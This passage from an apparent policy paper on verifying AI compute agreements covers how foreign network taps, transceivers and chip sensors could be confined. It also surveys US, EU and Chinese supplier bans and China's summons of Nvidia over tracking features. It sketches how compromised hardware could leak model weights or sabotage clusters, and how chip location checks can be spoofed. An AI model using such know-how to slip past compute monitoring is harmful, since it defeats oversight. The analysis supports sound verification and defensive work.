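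A country could therefore follow the toolbox and still keep Huawei's radios. Germany says it took the toolbox's recommendations into account in its 2024 decision and has put them into national law. Some other countries excluded Huawei entirely, and some did little. El Español's *Alemania allana el camino para expulsar a Huawei* (2026) describes Germany and Spain as the two EU countries most exposed to Chinese suppliers, and reports that Spain has decided to keep Huawei in its mobile networks.

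In January 2026 the Commission proposed revising the EU's Cybersecurity Act to make the phase-out compulsory. The EU would publish a list of high-risk suppliers, and mobile operators would then have 36 months to remove those suppliers' key components. The proposal also allows restrictions in other critical sectors after risk assessments. National governments would lose much of their power to decide these matters, including whether a foreign radio is safe enough when trusted software controls it.

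The proposal needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states to become law, and operators are still lobbying against it. Seyfferth (2026) reported on November 21, in *Telekom fordert Widerstand gegen den Cyber Security Act*, that Deutsche Telekom had called on the German government to resist the proposal.

### A sensor on the outer link

A data center's outer link is a good place to test confinement, because an optical splitter can give a tap there a copy of the traffic and no other connection to the network. An operator cannot move a model's weights into the tap by changing software, as it can move a 5G function to the edge.

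A tap with fixed firmware would also avoid most of Gilding's objections about maintenance and updates. If the tap failed, the data center would keep running, so the host would not be under pressure to accept an emergency patch. The host could also encrypt each piece of its traffic with a separate key before it reached the splitter, and reveal only the pieces that the inspecting side chose to check.

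If a rival designed the tap alone, ASD's objection about design would remain, because the rival would know the tap's hidden functions and the host would not. The host would still have to check every record before releasing it. An Australian official who applied the 2018 wording literally would still refuse the tap, because a foreign government could certainly direct its maker. The 2025 guidance leaves a little more room, because it accepts that some exposure is unavoidable. It also requires that, when third parties manage parts of a network, the operator be able to cut their access unilaterally, log everything they do and audit them frequently. A host could demand the same for a tap.

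Germany's 2024 approach would suit the tap better. The host would accept foreign hardware but control its power supply, its physical connections and the release of its records. Even the regulator's new argument about widespread outages would not apply to a tap that only receives light.

### A sensor beside the AI chips

Confinement is much harder for sensors placed beside the chips. Suppose a model's trillion one-byte parameters are spread evenly over 64 chips. Each chip then holds about 16 gigabytes of the model, and a tap on its links might pick up some of that data along with the results of the computation. One compromised tap would expose only part of the model, but if all 64 taps had the same design, they could all have the same hidden function.

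A tap on the proprietary links between chips might become part of the machine it monitors, so a faulty or malicious one could interrupt the computation. The traffic is so fast that the host would also struggle to keep its own copy for checking the tap's records. Australia's reasoning would clearly exclude the tap if a rival had designed it. Germany might have looked for a way to control it in 2024, but its regulator's argument against foreign base stations would now count against the tap too.

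A power meter is easier to confine than a tap, because the host can limit what reaches it. Frequent readings could leak data, so the host might place a simple electrical filter between the chip's power supply and the meter to smooth out rapid changes. The meter then could not record those changes, whatever its firmware did.

But the German model fails for treaty sensors, because only the operator and its government have to trust the software that controls a German base station. The inspecting side would also have to trust a treaty sensor and its filter, so the two sides would have to divide control. The host could decide what reaches the sensor and what leaves the building, and could disconnect the sensor in an emergency as long as the inspecting side would notice. Neither side should be able to change the measurement afterwards. A filter made of a few standard parts might be simple enough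 for both sides to test.

The difference between the two locations may also shrink, as it has between core and edge in 5G. If a company trains one model across several data centers, traffic that used to stay between its chips will travel over the outer links. A tap there still could not interrupt that traffic, but any weakness in the host's encryption would expose much more data. An agreement could guard against this by classifying sensors by the data that reaches them and requiring a new security review whenever the host changes how it uses the link.

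## Chinese optical parts in American AI data centers

American AI data centers already contain foreign equipment in the places where a treaty sensor would be hardest to confine. Much of the traffic between their servers passes through optical transceivers, and Chinese companies make most of the world's supply. According to press reports, US officials drafted a ban in 2026 on importing new Chinese transceiver models, but they had not announced one by early December.

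### What a transceiver can do to the traffic

An optical transceiver is a small module at the end of an optical fiber, usually plugged into a server or a switch. It turns electrical signals into pulses of light, and a second module at the other end turns the light back into electrical signals. According to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US wants Chinese optics out of its AI data centres*, every rack in a modern AI cluster depends on these modules, and some data centers need millions of them.

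The transceiver is probably the closest commercial comparison for a network tap, because both handle an AI cluster's traffic. A transceiver on an 800-gigabit link carries 100 gigabytes a second, so a model with a trillion one-byte parameters could pass through it in ten seconds. The transceiver is more dangerous in one respect, because the link goes down if it fails, whereas a tap can work from a copy of the light supplied by a passive splitter. But a transceiver normally keeps almost nothing of what it carries, while a tap is built to record.

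A fast transceiver contains a small controller with its own firmware and a processor that cleans up the signal. The switch reads the transceiver's temperature and power through the controller, and on many models it can also load new firmware. Someone could therefore build in a hidden function at the factory or add one in a later update.

Sabotage would be the easiest attack. A module could turn off its laser on a set date, or add errors that slow the cluster by forcing servers to resend data. Technicians can replace one bad module in minutes. But if a cluster had 100,000 modules from one maker and each swap took five minutes, 50 technicians working around the clock would need about a week, as well as 100,000 spares.

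Stealing data would be harder because the module has no outside connection of its own. Its maker could build in a way to recognize valuable data, but the module would have to hide that data in traffic already leaving the building. A module on an outside link could do this more easily than one deep inside the cluster. A module could also try to alter a program as it passes between two machines, or attack the switch through the controller.

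Encryption would block much of this. If servers or switches encrypt and authenticate the traffic before it reaches the module, the module receives only scrambled data, and the machine at the other end rejects anything altered. The module could still observe how much traffic flows and when, or cut the link. In its July order on components, the FCC warned that a compromised part can undermine encryption, but this applies mainly to parts that hold the keys, and an ordinary transceiver does not hold them. Operators have a reason to leave their fastest internal links unencrypted, however, because encryption at such speeds costs money and can add delay.

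### From the August reports to December

Reuters first reported the plan on August 4. Four unnamed sources cited in Gulf Times' *Trump administration drafting ban on Chinese data center devices, sources say* (2026) said that the FCC was working on a ban on imports of new models of Chinese data center devices. Officials hoped to publish it before the end of the year. They wanted to prevent Chinese companies from stealing data, installing malware or disrupting service, and to act before Chinese parts became entrenched in American infrastructure. The sources also said that the FCC might still change the measure or drop it.

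Governments had the same fears of spying and sabotage about Huawei and Kaspersky. The FCC has not published any evidence of a compromised transceiver, but it did not need evidence of compromise to list foreign routers or inverters.

The companies most exposed were Zhongji Innolight and Eoptolink, two Chinese makers whose customers include the largest American cloud companies. Innolight's shares fell as much as 16 percent the day after the report. The Pentagon had put the company on its list of alleged Chinese military companies in June, a designation Innolight disputes, according to Electronics360. That list is separate from the Covered List. Hendel and Desrochers (2026) found in *Trump's China crackdown could target AI data center gear* that industry officials were worried about how much a ban would cover.

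Chinese companies made about two-thirds of all optical transceivers shipped worldwide in 2025 and earned about 60 percent of the revenue from those used in data communications, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint cited in Kwon (2026), *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외…AI 데이터센터 업계 '안도'*. Innolight alone has about 27 percent of the market for data center transceivers. These are all global figures, so the Chinese share in American AI data centers could be higher or lower.

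American technology companies objected quickly. On August 13 the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a lobbying group, asked the FCC not to add transceivers to its list. John Miller, the group's general counsel, said a ban could nearly halt data center construction, because AI chips that companies had already bought would sit unused until someone could connect them. AsiaOne's *Microsoft presses Trump to scuttle ban on Chinese data centre tech* (2026) reports that Microsoft and a handful of other companies took similar concerns to White House officials a few weeks after the first Reuters story. Amazon, Google, Meta, CoreWeave and Cisco also attended the meeting, and executives said American companies might need up to a decade to comply.

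In mid-September, Kwon, citing the South China Morning Post, and Lee and Cheng (2026), in *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs*, reported that the FCC had left transceivers out of its final rules on equipment authorization. This did not necessarily mean that the industry had won, because the rules were almost certainly the component order that the FCC had adopted on July 22, before the first report of a transceiver ban. The order took effect on October 13, 30 days after its official publication, so it was published at about the time of these articles.

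The order can apply to transceivers if a listed company makes them, according to BTW Media, and two of the comments that the FCC cited in support of the rule named transceivers as an example. The order therefore covers a Huawei transceiver but not one from a Chinese company that is not on the list. The September news meant only that the FCC had not yet acted against Chinese transceivers as a category.

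In October Morgan Stanley told clients that the administration was considering a ban limited to transceivers that can carry 3.2 terabits a second. Two of Reuters' sources confirmed in November that officials were considering this threshold. Manufacturers do not expect to mass-produce these transceivers until 2028, and widespread installation would follow in 2029.

In the latest detailed account, from November 18, AsiaOne's *Trump's China data centre curb advances despite Amazon, Google, Meta lobbying* (2026) reports that three people familiar with the measure said it was moving forward, though the administration could still shelve it. The article attributes the momentum partly to a scandal involving the American AI chipmaker Nvidia that had led to calls for a tougher line on China. The scandal was unrelated to transceiver security.

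| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Rule against digital components, including transceivers, from companies on the Covered List | Adopted in July, in force since October 13 |
| Bill to keep Chinese-made transceivers out of sensitive federal systems | Introduced in Congress in September |
| Ban on importing new Chinese transceivers | Known only from unnamed sources; the FCC has proposed nothing publicly |
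| Limiting that ban to 3.2-terabit models | Reported as under consideration |

### Why the parts are still allowed

The United States has some of the world's broadest bans on foreign equipment, but it has so far tolerated Chinese parts inside its AI data centers, where replacing them would be costly. The lesson is limited because the toleration may end soon, and some of it would have happened anyway, since American bans usually spare equipment that is already installed. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026) complains that thousands of authorized devices with components from listed companies remain in use across the country. Sparing installed equipment does not explain why companies may still import new Chinese transceivers but not new models of Chinese drones or routers.

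The FCC's draft ban on Chinese transceivers suggests that officials see some danger in them, even though no agency has published a finding against them and a module that handles only encrypted traffic is a poor tool for spying. The House Select Committee on China has also objected, saying that a company on the Pentagon's list "should not be wiring America's data centers".

The 3.2-terabit threshold is better evidence of what officials are weighing. It makes much more sense as a way to wait for other suppliers to be ready than as a measure of danger, because a slower module can turn off its laser just as easily as a faster one. Coherent and Lumentum, the main American competitors, cannot yet replace the Chinese companies, according to a report by the Foundation for American Innovation that Reuters cites. A threshold that affects few purchases before 2028 would give the two American companies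 time to expand.

Dependence is therefore the most convincing explanation, but it has also been a reason for excluding foreign products. Keller and Heckman's *Communications and Technology Alert* quotes the government's finding that foreign inverters posed an unacceptable risk because of the "lack of a secure U.S. supply chain". The United States depends on foreign suppliers for both inverters and transceivers, yet it restricted inverters within a day of the finding and has hesitated for months over transceivers.

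The difference may lie in how soon a ban would hurt. Households can manage with router models that are already approved, but AI companies are constantly building data centers and want faster links in each generation, so a ban on new models would affect them much sooner. Officials may think that p × H, the expected harm from a compromised transceiver, justifies a ban once American factories can supply the parts, but that C is too high until then.

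The companies' lobbying is hard to separate from their dependence on Chinese parts, because that dependence was their main argument. They have an interest in cheap supplies, and the estimate of up to a decade came from them. Counterpoint, which does not buy the parts, agreed that a ban would raise the companies' costs and leave expensive AI chips underused. Yet industry pressure does not usually stop the FCC. In May, eight trade groups, including ITI, asked for "narrow, risk-based measures" in CCIA's *Multi Association Letter to Chairman Carr on Covered List Expansion* (2026), and two months later the FCC added inverters and robots to its Covered List. The cloud companies probably had more influence because the administration wants what they are building, but the sources in November said the ban was advancing despite their objections.

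Trade diplomacy may have contributed as well. China has said that it will respond to measures that harm its interests. AsiaOne describes Trump as more dovish toward Beijing in his second term, during which he has faced Chinese export controls on rare earths. But a general wish to avoid a quarrel with China can't explain why transceivers were treated differently, because the FCC restricted drones, routers, inverters and robots during the same period.

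American companies warned the White House that China could stop exporting indium phosphide, which American factories need to make their own transceivers. The United States would then lose Chinese modules and some of the means to replace them. But Kwon notes that Chinese makers also rely on foreign suppliers for some of the most advanced parts in their modules.

All of this rests on one episode that is still unfolding, and much of what is known about it comes from anonymous sources. If the FCC banned current models next month, the argument about dependence would look much weaker.

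### Who would lobby for a treaty sensor

Microsoft and the others defended Chinese transceivers because AI chips are useless without a way to connect them. The same companies would have good reason to lobby against a treaty sensor, because it would add expense and might leak information, and a data center runs just as well without one. Officials also say they want to stop Chinese parts before they become entrenched, and treaty sensors are easiest to stop now, before anyone has installed them.

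An agreement could create the missing commercial need by allowing large clusters to run only while approved sensors were working. A late delivery of sensors would then leave chips idle, just as a shortage of transceivers would, so operators would want the government to let the sensors in quickly, even though they would probably have opposed the agreement itself. The inspecting side, however, could newly put pressure on the host by withholding spare sensors to hold up its data centers. The host could reduce this risk by stockpiling many spares that both sides had already vetted, and by insisting that a cluster could keep running for some months after a sensor failed.

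Supporters of a sensor could also use the transceivers to argue for consistency. If American officials let Chinese modules that no government inspector has examined carry an AI cluster's traffic, they cannot easily claim that a jointly vetted tap, which receives only a copy of the light, is too dangerous on technical grounds. Their best reply would be that allowing the modules is a mistake they intend to correct, and that one exposure does not make another safe. The sensor would also send readings to a rival government by design, which no transceiver is supposed to do.

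The planned ban could affect the sensor directly. A tap on a fiber needs its own optical receiver, which must be fast enough for the link. If data centers move to 3.2-terabit links and the United States bans Chinese transceivers of that speed, a Chinese-built tap might fall under the ban because of its receiver, depending on the wording. The designers could buy the receiver from an American or Japanese company, but China would then have to vet it as carefully as the United States vets the rest of the tap.

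## China's replacement of foreign hardware and software

American officials hesitate to ban Chinese transceivers because American factories cannot yet replace them. China is in a similar position with American AI chips, but it has been preparing for years to do without foreign suppliers in most of the state's computing, from office software to data centers. Chinese rules mostly list what agencies should buy, whereas American rules mostly ban imports, and every product on the Chinese approved lists comes from a Chinese company.

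### Xinchuang and Document 79

Chinese officials call the program Xinchuang, which roughly means "IT innovation" and implies technology that is secure and trustworthy. Lin (2024), in *China Intensifies Push to ‘Delete America’ From Its Technology*, reports that Chinese buyers first replaced hardware from companies such as Dell, IBM and Cisco and then turned to software. In 2018 the customs office in Ningbo said it preferred Dell or Hewlett Packard servers with Intel processors. Five years later it asked for Chinese servers with Huawei chips.

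In September 2022, the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC), which oversees state companies, issued Document 79, the program's best-known order. According to Lin, it requires state companies in finance, energy and other sectors to replace the foreign software in their IT systems by 2027 and to report progress every quarter. Senior officials and executives could read the order but not copy it.

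SASAC's website has a document with the same number, the *Notice on the Initiative to Launch Value Creation Benchmarking Against World-Class Enterprises* (2022), which tells state companies to measure themselves against the world's best firms. It encourages research in areas that matter to national security, but its translators at Georgetown University point out that it does not mention removing foreign software. Its main deadline is 2025. SASAC may have published a version without the sensitive part, or two documents may share a number. Either way, outsiders know the 2027 deadline only from the press and financial analysts.

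In *央国企信创有望加速，信创迎来 2.0 阶段*, one of those analysts, Miao (2024), reads the order as requiring complete replacement by 2027, but notes that tight budgets had slowed government purchases. Chen (2025), at another Chinese brokerage, found that the replacement of databases and operating systems was still far from the goal in April 2025. Lin's sources said some state companies were slow to replace software that their main business depended on, because they doubted the domestic versions were stable enough. One local official recalled that opening and closing a spreadsheet on Kylin, a Chinese operating system, took a whole day in 2016. He compared the latest version to Windows 7, released in 2009.

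### The approved lists

On December 26, 2023, China's finance and industry ministries released purchasing guidelines for government computers. The same day, a state testing agency published its first list of "safe and reliable" products. The list includes 18 processors, six operating systems and 11 databases, all Chinese, according to Data Center Dynamics. Reports differ on how strict the guidelines are. Fortune (2024) describes an order to use only approved processors, but Verdict says that agencies above the township level must give approved products priority and that some foreign technology may still be permitted. The approvals last three years, so the first expire this month unless the agency has renewed them.

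The lists allow products based on foreign ideas. OODA Loop notes that Chinese processor makers use architectures from Intel (x86) and the British company Arm as well as homegrown ones, and that the approved operating systems derive from Linux, which programmers around the world write together. An architecture defines the instructions a chip must execute, and a Chinese company can design its own circuits to carry them out. Chinese companies control all the approved products. A sensor that American and Chinese engineers designed together might meet that standard if a Chinese company built it from the complete design.

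AI chips came later. In December 2025, China added processors from Huawei and Cambricon to a purchasing list for ministries and state companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *China starts list of government-approved AI hardware suppliers*. *China Debuts First AI Chip Security List* (Li, 2026) reports that in May 2026 China published a separate list of nine AI chips from seven Chinese makers that had passed a security evaluation. Tom's Hardware describes this list as a de facto catalog for everyone Xinchuang covers. Cambricon was not on it. The company may have failed the evaluation or not applied, but being Chinese was evidently not enough to get a chip listed.

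### The Micron review

China's published rules on cybersecurity reviews require an operator of critical infrastructure, such as a bank or a power grid company, to apply for a review before it buys a network product that may affect national security. The authorities can also start a review themselves. Reviewers consider whether someone could use the product to control or disrupt the infrastructure, and whether politics, diplomacy or trade disputes could interrupt the product's supply. The supplier must promise not to take users' data or control their equipment illegally, and not to cut off deliveries or support without good reason.

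An American supplier cannot be sure of keeping the last promise, because the US government could forbid it to deliver and has repeatedly ordered American companies to stop supplying Chinese customers. China therefore worries about American companies much as the United States worried about Kaspersky.

On March 31, 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China announced a review of Micron, the largest American maker of memory chips. Seven weeks later it said that Micron's products had relatively serious cybersecurity problems and posed a major risk to the supply chain of critical infrastructure. It told operators of that infrastructure to stop buying them. It did not say publicly what the problems were, which products had them or whether Micron could fix them.

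Retaliation and a wish to depend less on an American supplier seem more likely motives for excluding Micron than a discovered backdoor. Seven months before the decision, the United States had imposed sweeping controls on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Excluding Micron was a fairly easy way to retaliate, because South Korean and Chinese companies could supply the same kinds of memory. An ordinary memory chip also has no way of sending data anywhere, so it is poorly suited to spying. The reviewers may still have found a real problem, since Micron also makes solid-state drives, which contain a controller with its own firmware, and a corrupted controller could alter or hide data.

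Micron warned investors that the ban could reduce its worldwide revenue by a low double-digit percentage. Within weeks it announced that it would invest about $600 million more in its Xi'an factory, but this did not win back the business. In October 2025 Reuters reported that Micron would stop supplying server chips to data centers in China, though it would still sell to Chinese carmakers and phone makers. The ban formally covered only critical infrastructure, but it had hurt Micron's sales to Chinese data centers generally.

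### Domestic chips in state-funded data centers

In November 2025, two unnamed sources told Reuters that Chinese government guidance allowed only domestic AI chips in new data centers with any state funding. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and regulators would decide on projects further along case by case. StratNews Global's *China Orders State-Funded Data Centres To Use Domestic AI Chips* mentions the Micron ban as a precedent for this much larger step. Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025), which carried the Reuters report, says most Chinese data centers have received some state money. But the sources did not say which agency had issued the guidance, and it was unclear whether it applied nationwide.

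The 30 percent rule makes more sense as a way to limit costs than as a measure of danger, as does the 3.2-terabit threshold that American officials reportedly considered for transceivers. Replacing Nvidia chips costs more late in construction, because engineers have by then designed the power supply, cooling and software around them. The Chinese guidance was harsher than the American threshold in that it required some operators to remove chips they had already installed.

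A year later, American chips are still widespread. Reuters reviewed more than 150 Chinese tenders, contracts and company filings and found over $3 billion in projects designed around restricted Nvidia processors (AsiaOne, *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects*, 2026). Some belong to ventures backed by local governments. The total includes buildings and planned purchases, so it does not show how many chips are running. The research firm IDC estimated that Nvidia accounted for 34 percent of AI accelerator shipments in China in the first half of 2026, although Nvidia says it is effectively shut out of that market.

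Beijing has also openly allowed some American chips in. In early 2026 Washington began to approve sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful but older AI chip, and this time China held back the imports. Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, reports that in July the government was preparing to let selected companies buy limited numbers, provided they explained why no Chinese chip would do. The first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, followed in August under case-by-case import licenses. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, adds that most of the chips each company may buy under its American license must stay outside the mainland.

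By November, about 600,000 H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Beijing has been more open to a weaker Nvidia product, the RTX Pro 5500, and has signaled that it could allow some companies to buy it, according to Liu's *China Weighs Allowing Purchases of New Nvidia Chips by ByteDance, Alibaba*. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have since ordered more than three million, with a combined list price above $35 billion.

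Officials reportedly wanted companies to use the American H200 for training models and Chinese chips for inference, which means running the finished models. This division makes more sense if officials were considering where Chinese chips are good enough than if they mainly feared that American chips would steal secrets. Training exposes the weights of China's newest models to the chips, and inference exposes both weights and users' data, so a spy would be interested in either.

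The limits on quantity also fit this explanation. Buying 10,000 suspect chips instead of 100,000 would make a company less dependent on Nvidia and leave more of the market to Huawei, but the company could still suffer a serious leak. The long-term plans also leave some room for foreign products. *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) describes a draft five-year plan for a national network of AI data centers in which 80 percent of the technology would be Chinese.

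### The instruction on security software

China's closest counterpart to the Kaspersky ban is an order that Reuters reported in January 2026. The authorities had told companies to stop using security software from more than a dozen American and Israeli firms, including Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet, Check Point and CrowdStrike. According to three people briefed on the matter, officials feared that the software could collect confidential information and send it abroad (The Star, *Beijing tells Chinese firms to stop using US and Israeli cybersecurity software*, 2026).

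The written directive, which Bloomberg saw, told organizations to find the products and replace them with Chinese ones by the first half of 2026, according to *China bans cybersecurity products from top US, Israeli firms* (Lee, 2026). It also accused the suppliers of ties to intelligence agencies but gave no evidence. A securities regulator's notice mentioned "security issues" in Palo Alto's products but did not describe them.

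The technical argument against this software is as good as the American one against Kaspersky. But the choice of companies suggests that officials did not start from faults in particular products. CrowdStrike, SentinelOne, Recorded Future and Claroty all said they did not sell in China, so there was probably little of their software in Chinese networks to inspect. The list also includes Imperva, which the French defense company Thales bought in 2023. Retaliation may have contributed, since in the preceding months Check Point and Palo Alto had each published a report on hacking they linked to China.

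Reuters could not establish how many companies had received the instruction, so it is hard to judge how much software they replaced before the deadline in the middle of this year.

### Published rules and unpublished orders

| Measure | Published | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|
| Document 79 | A notice about performance and innovation | The reported order to replace foreign software by 2027 |
| Approved products | Purchasing guidelines and "safe and reliable" lists | The AI purchasing list reported in December 2025 |
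| Micron review | The review rules and the decision | The technical findings |
| State-funded data centers | Nothing | Guidance described by two unnamed sources |
| Security software | Nothing | A directive that Bloomberg saw |

Beijing can easily relax an unpublished order. It could let in some H200 chips without publicly changing a rule, whereas Washington might need an act of Congress to admit network taps built by Huawei. But Beijing could also reimpose such an order overnight. If China hosted foreign sensors, the inspecting side would have trouble learning what officials had privately told data center operators to do with them, so an agreement would need China to publish its rules on the sensors.

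### Source code reviews and a government edition of Windows

China sometimes responded to its suspicions of a foreign product by inspecting it instead of replacing it. Microsoft agreed in 2003 to let the Chinese government read the Windows source code, and in 2016 it opened a center in Beijing where officials could examine its products. IBM let Chinese officials inspect some of its code in a controlled room in 2015.

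The most ambitious arrangement was Windows 10 China Government Edition, which Microsoft announced in 2017. Microsoft developed it through a joint venture with China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned company that supplies the military. It left out features that officials did not need, such as Microsoft's online file storage. It also let the government use its own encryption and manage both updates and the data that computers send to Microsoft. Chinese customs and the city of Shanghai were among the first users.

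Microsoft had answered many of the objections a government could raise about spying, but every operating system on China's 2023 approved list was Chinese, and the guidelines aimed to phase out Windows in government. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which had also worked through a Chinese joint venture, said in 2023 that it would sell its 49 percent stake.

Neither government has explained in detail why the Windows arrangement lost favor, but it had two clear weaknesses. Officials who read the source code still had to verify that their computers ran the same code, which Britain's inspectors struggled to do with Huawei. China also still depended on Microsoft, because Windows was enormous and constantly changing, and the joint venture could adapt it but could not have maintained all of it alone. If Washington had ordered Microsoft to stop supporting it, China would have been in difficulty.

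The special edition of Windows was also useful mainly while Chinese alternatives were poor. Once Kylin could open spreadsheets reasonably quickly, officials had less reason to tolerate Windows. Licenses for the H200 could similarly stop when Huawei's chips catch up. A treaty sensor might last longer, because China could not replace it with a purely Chinese device unless the inspecting side trusted that device too.

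### Surveillance, supply cut-offs and industrial policy

China had good evidence for its fear of surveillance. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), revealed that American agencies had hacked Chinese mobile communications, universities and companies. Documents he leaked also described how the NSA intercepted American-made routers on their way to foreign customers and implanted surveillance tools, which it could do without the manufacturer's cooperation or knowledge. Lin writes that the disclosures strengthened Xi Jinping's resolve to use domestic technology.

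China's fear of being cut off from American suppliers became urgent in 2018, when the United States barred American companies from supplying ZTE, and ZTE had to halt its main business within weeks. The United States then restricted Huawei in 2019 and imposed broad chip controls in October 2022, a month after Document 79.

China also wants to protect domestic industry. Its state sector spent about $6.6 trillion in 2022, and directing even a small part of that to Chinese software companies gives them income and users whose complaints help them improve. Chinese vendors took more than half of the country's database market for the first time that year. Chinese officials also make buyers justify each H200 and wait for their chips. They would have less reason to do this if they feared only spying or cut-offs, because companies could stockpile American chips while Washington allowed it.

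These motives usually support the same measures, so no single measure fully distinguishes them. Concern about surveillance best explains the instruction on security software. The treatment of AI chips has much more to do with securing supply and supporting domestic industry, although officials also cited security when they discouraged purchases of Nvidia chips in 2025. That year, regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking features in its H20 chip. Document 79 probably reflects all three motives, because email and personnel systems hold sensitive data, Washington could cut off their maintenance, and Chinese companies wanted the contracts.

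### A sensor that China builds or helps to build

All three of China's motives for replacing foreign technology would apply to a sensor built in America. The United States could hide something in the sensor or have an agency intercept it in transit. It could also withhold spare parts, and no Chinese company would earn anything from the sensor.

If Chinese companies built the sensor from a shared design, the industrial objection would largely disappear, and the market for sensors would be small compared with the market for AI chips. China would still have reason to fear a cut-off if the sensor needed an advanced American chip, because a new export restriction could block the supply even if the factory were in Shanghai. Designers could avoid this by using older chips, which Chinese factories make in large numbers and laboratories can examine more easily.

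China's approved lists would also make it difficult for China and the United States to use identical sensors. A Huawei processor could satisfy China's purchasing rules, but the FCC would not authorize a new device that contained it. The two countries would need a Chinese chipmaker that Washington had not listed, or a Chinese exemption for a foreign chip. They could also agree on one open design and each build it with their own chips, but then inspectors would have to vet two versions.

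Making the sensors in China would reduce Beijing's objection to surveillance but not remove it. American engineers who helped with the design might have left a weakness that their Chinese colleagues missed, and even a sensor that worked exactly as agreed would report on a Chinese data center to the United States or an international body. Beijing has accepted American chips for training because Chinese companies need the computing power. A sensor provides none, so China would have to want what the agreement gives it in return, such as equally good evidence about American data centers.

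## China's objection to tracking features in Nvidia chips

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether someone abroad could track its H20 chip or shut it down. American lawmakers had proposed a tracking function for exported chips two months earlier, and the proposal was still far from becoming law when China objected. This is the most direct evidence so far of how a host might react to a compliance function in AI hardware. But this function would enforce American export controls against China, and China had no say in it.

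### What the Chip Security Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* in the U.S. Congress on May 8, 2025, to stop smugglers from diverting advanced AI chips. In the first of two stages, the bill as introduced would give the Commerce Department 180 days from passage to require that exported chips carry some means of verifying their location. Exporters would have to report credible information that someone had moved a chip, passed it to another user or tampered with it. The department could also keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it.

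In the second stage, the Commerce and Defense Departments would have a year to study further functions, and Commerce would then have to require any it judged appropriate. The study would have to cover ways to verify what a chip is computing and "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. It would also have to consider whether such functions would create new vulnerabilities.

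Many proposed treaty sensors are also meant to verify what chips compute. The bill could therefore lead to a one-sided version of the monitoring that an AI agreement might need. A Chinese official could also reasonably take the bill's phrase "modify the functionality" to include disabling the chip.

### Locating a chip by timing its replies

One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies. A server at a known place sends the chip an unpredictable number, the chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it, and the server measures how long the signed reply takes to arrive. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip over fiber takes T milliseconds, the chip can be at most 200 × T / 2 kilometers away. If a server in Kuala Lumpur got a reply after 10 milliseconds, the chip would have to be within 1,000 kilometers, and therefore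 not in mainland China. Servers in several places can narrow the area further.

Slow equipment or an indirect cable route makes the chip look farther away than it is, but never closer. The method is therefore good at confirming that a chip is where its owner claims, but poor at finding a missing one. A smuggled chip in Shenzhen could fail to respond, and the lack of a response would show only that something might be wrong. Someone who extracted the secret key could also respond from a permitted country while the chip was elsewhere.

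Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that such location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is precise enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which of two neighboring data centers it is in. The checks also cannot show who is using a chip, so they would not detect a Chinese company renting one remotely.

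A location check only requires the chip to sign a number and send it back, which gives nobody power over the chip. It raises a fear of spying, although it need not reveal anything about the computation. A remote shutdown raises a fear of sabotage, because it requires the chip to carry out an outside command or to stop working when it lacks permission.

A location check could easily be turned into a way to shut chips down, however. If a chip worked only while it kept passing the check, whoever ran the check could stop the chip by withholding approval. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Chip Security Act, plans a separate bill along these lines. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), it would require a license to operate an advanced AI chip, and someone would have to verify the license before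 the chip could connect. A host that cannot fully inspect a chip would also struggle to confirm that the circuit answering location requests does nothing else.

### The summons of July 31, 2025

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) announced the summons in a short statement, which Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates into English. The CAC asserted that serious security problems in Nvidia's chips had recently been exposed. It added that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to have "tracking and location" features, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and "remote shutdown" technologies were already mature. It required Nvidia to explain the risks from "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20 and submit supporting material.

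The CAC published no technical evidence and did not name the experts. The official news report, China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), gave no evidence either. The regulator may have been thinking of Foster, a physicist who had said in May that "the technical tools" existed to keep powerful AI out of the wrong hands. But the technology could be mature without being present in the H20.

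The CAC could have made a somewhat stronger case by citing the AI Action Plan, which the White House had published a week earlier. The plan recommended exploring "new and existing location verification features" to make sure chips were not in countries of concern. The word "existing" suggests that American officials believed some chips could already help prove their location, although the plan does not mention the H20 in connection with these features.

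A summons is a fairly mild measure that Chinese law does not normally treat as a penalty. The CAC did not announce a formal review like the one that led to Micron losing much of its business. But the suspicion extended beyond the H20. Ten days earlier, the Ministry of State Security had warned that foreign chips, devices and software might contain deliberate backdoors, and suggested using domestic chips and operating systems for key confidential positions.

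Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them", as Tang (2025) reports in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*. In a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia also opposed such functions on principle and compared them to the Clipper Chip. The US National Security Agency promoted this encryption chip in 1993 with government access built in, and researchers soon found serious flaws in it. Nvidia said it supports optional software that the customer controls, but not a kill switch wired into a chip, which the customer could not remove.

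Outsiders cannot verify either Nvidia's denial or the CAC's suspicion, because nobody can examine every transistor in a working chip. Nvidia also had a strong commercial reason to make the denial, whether or not it was true.

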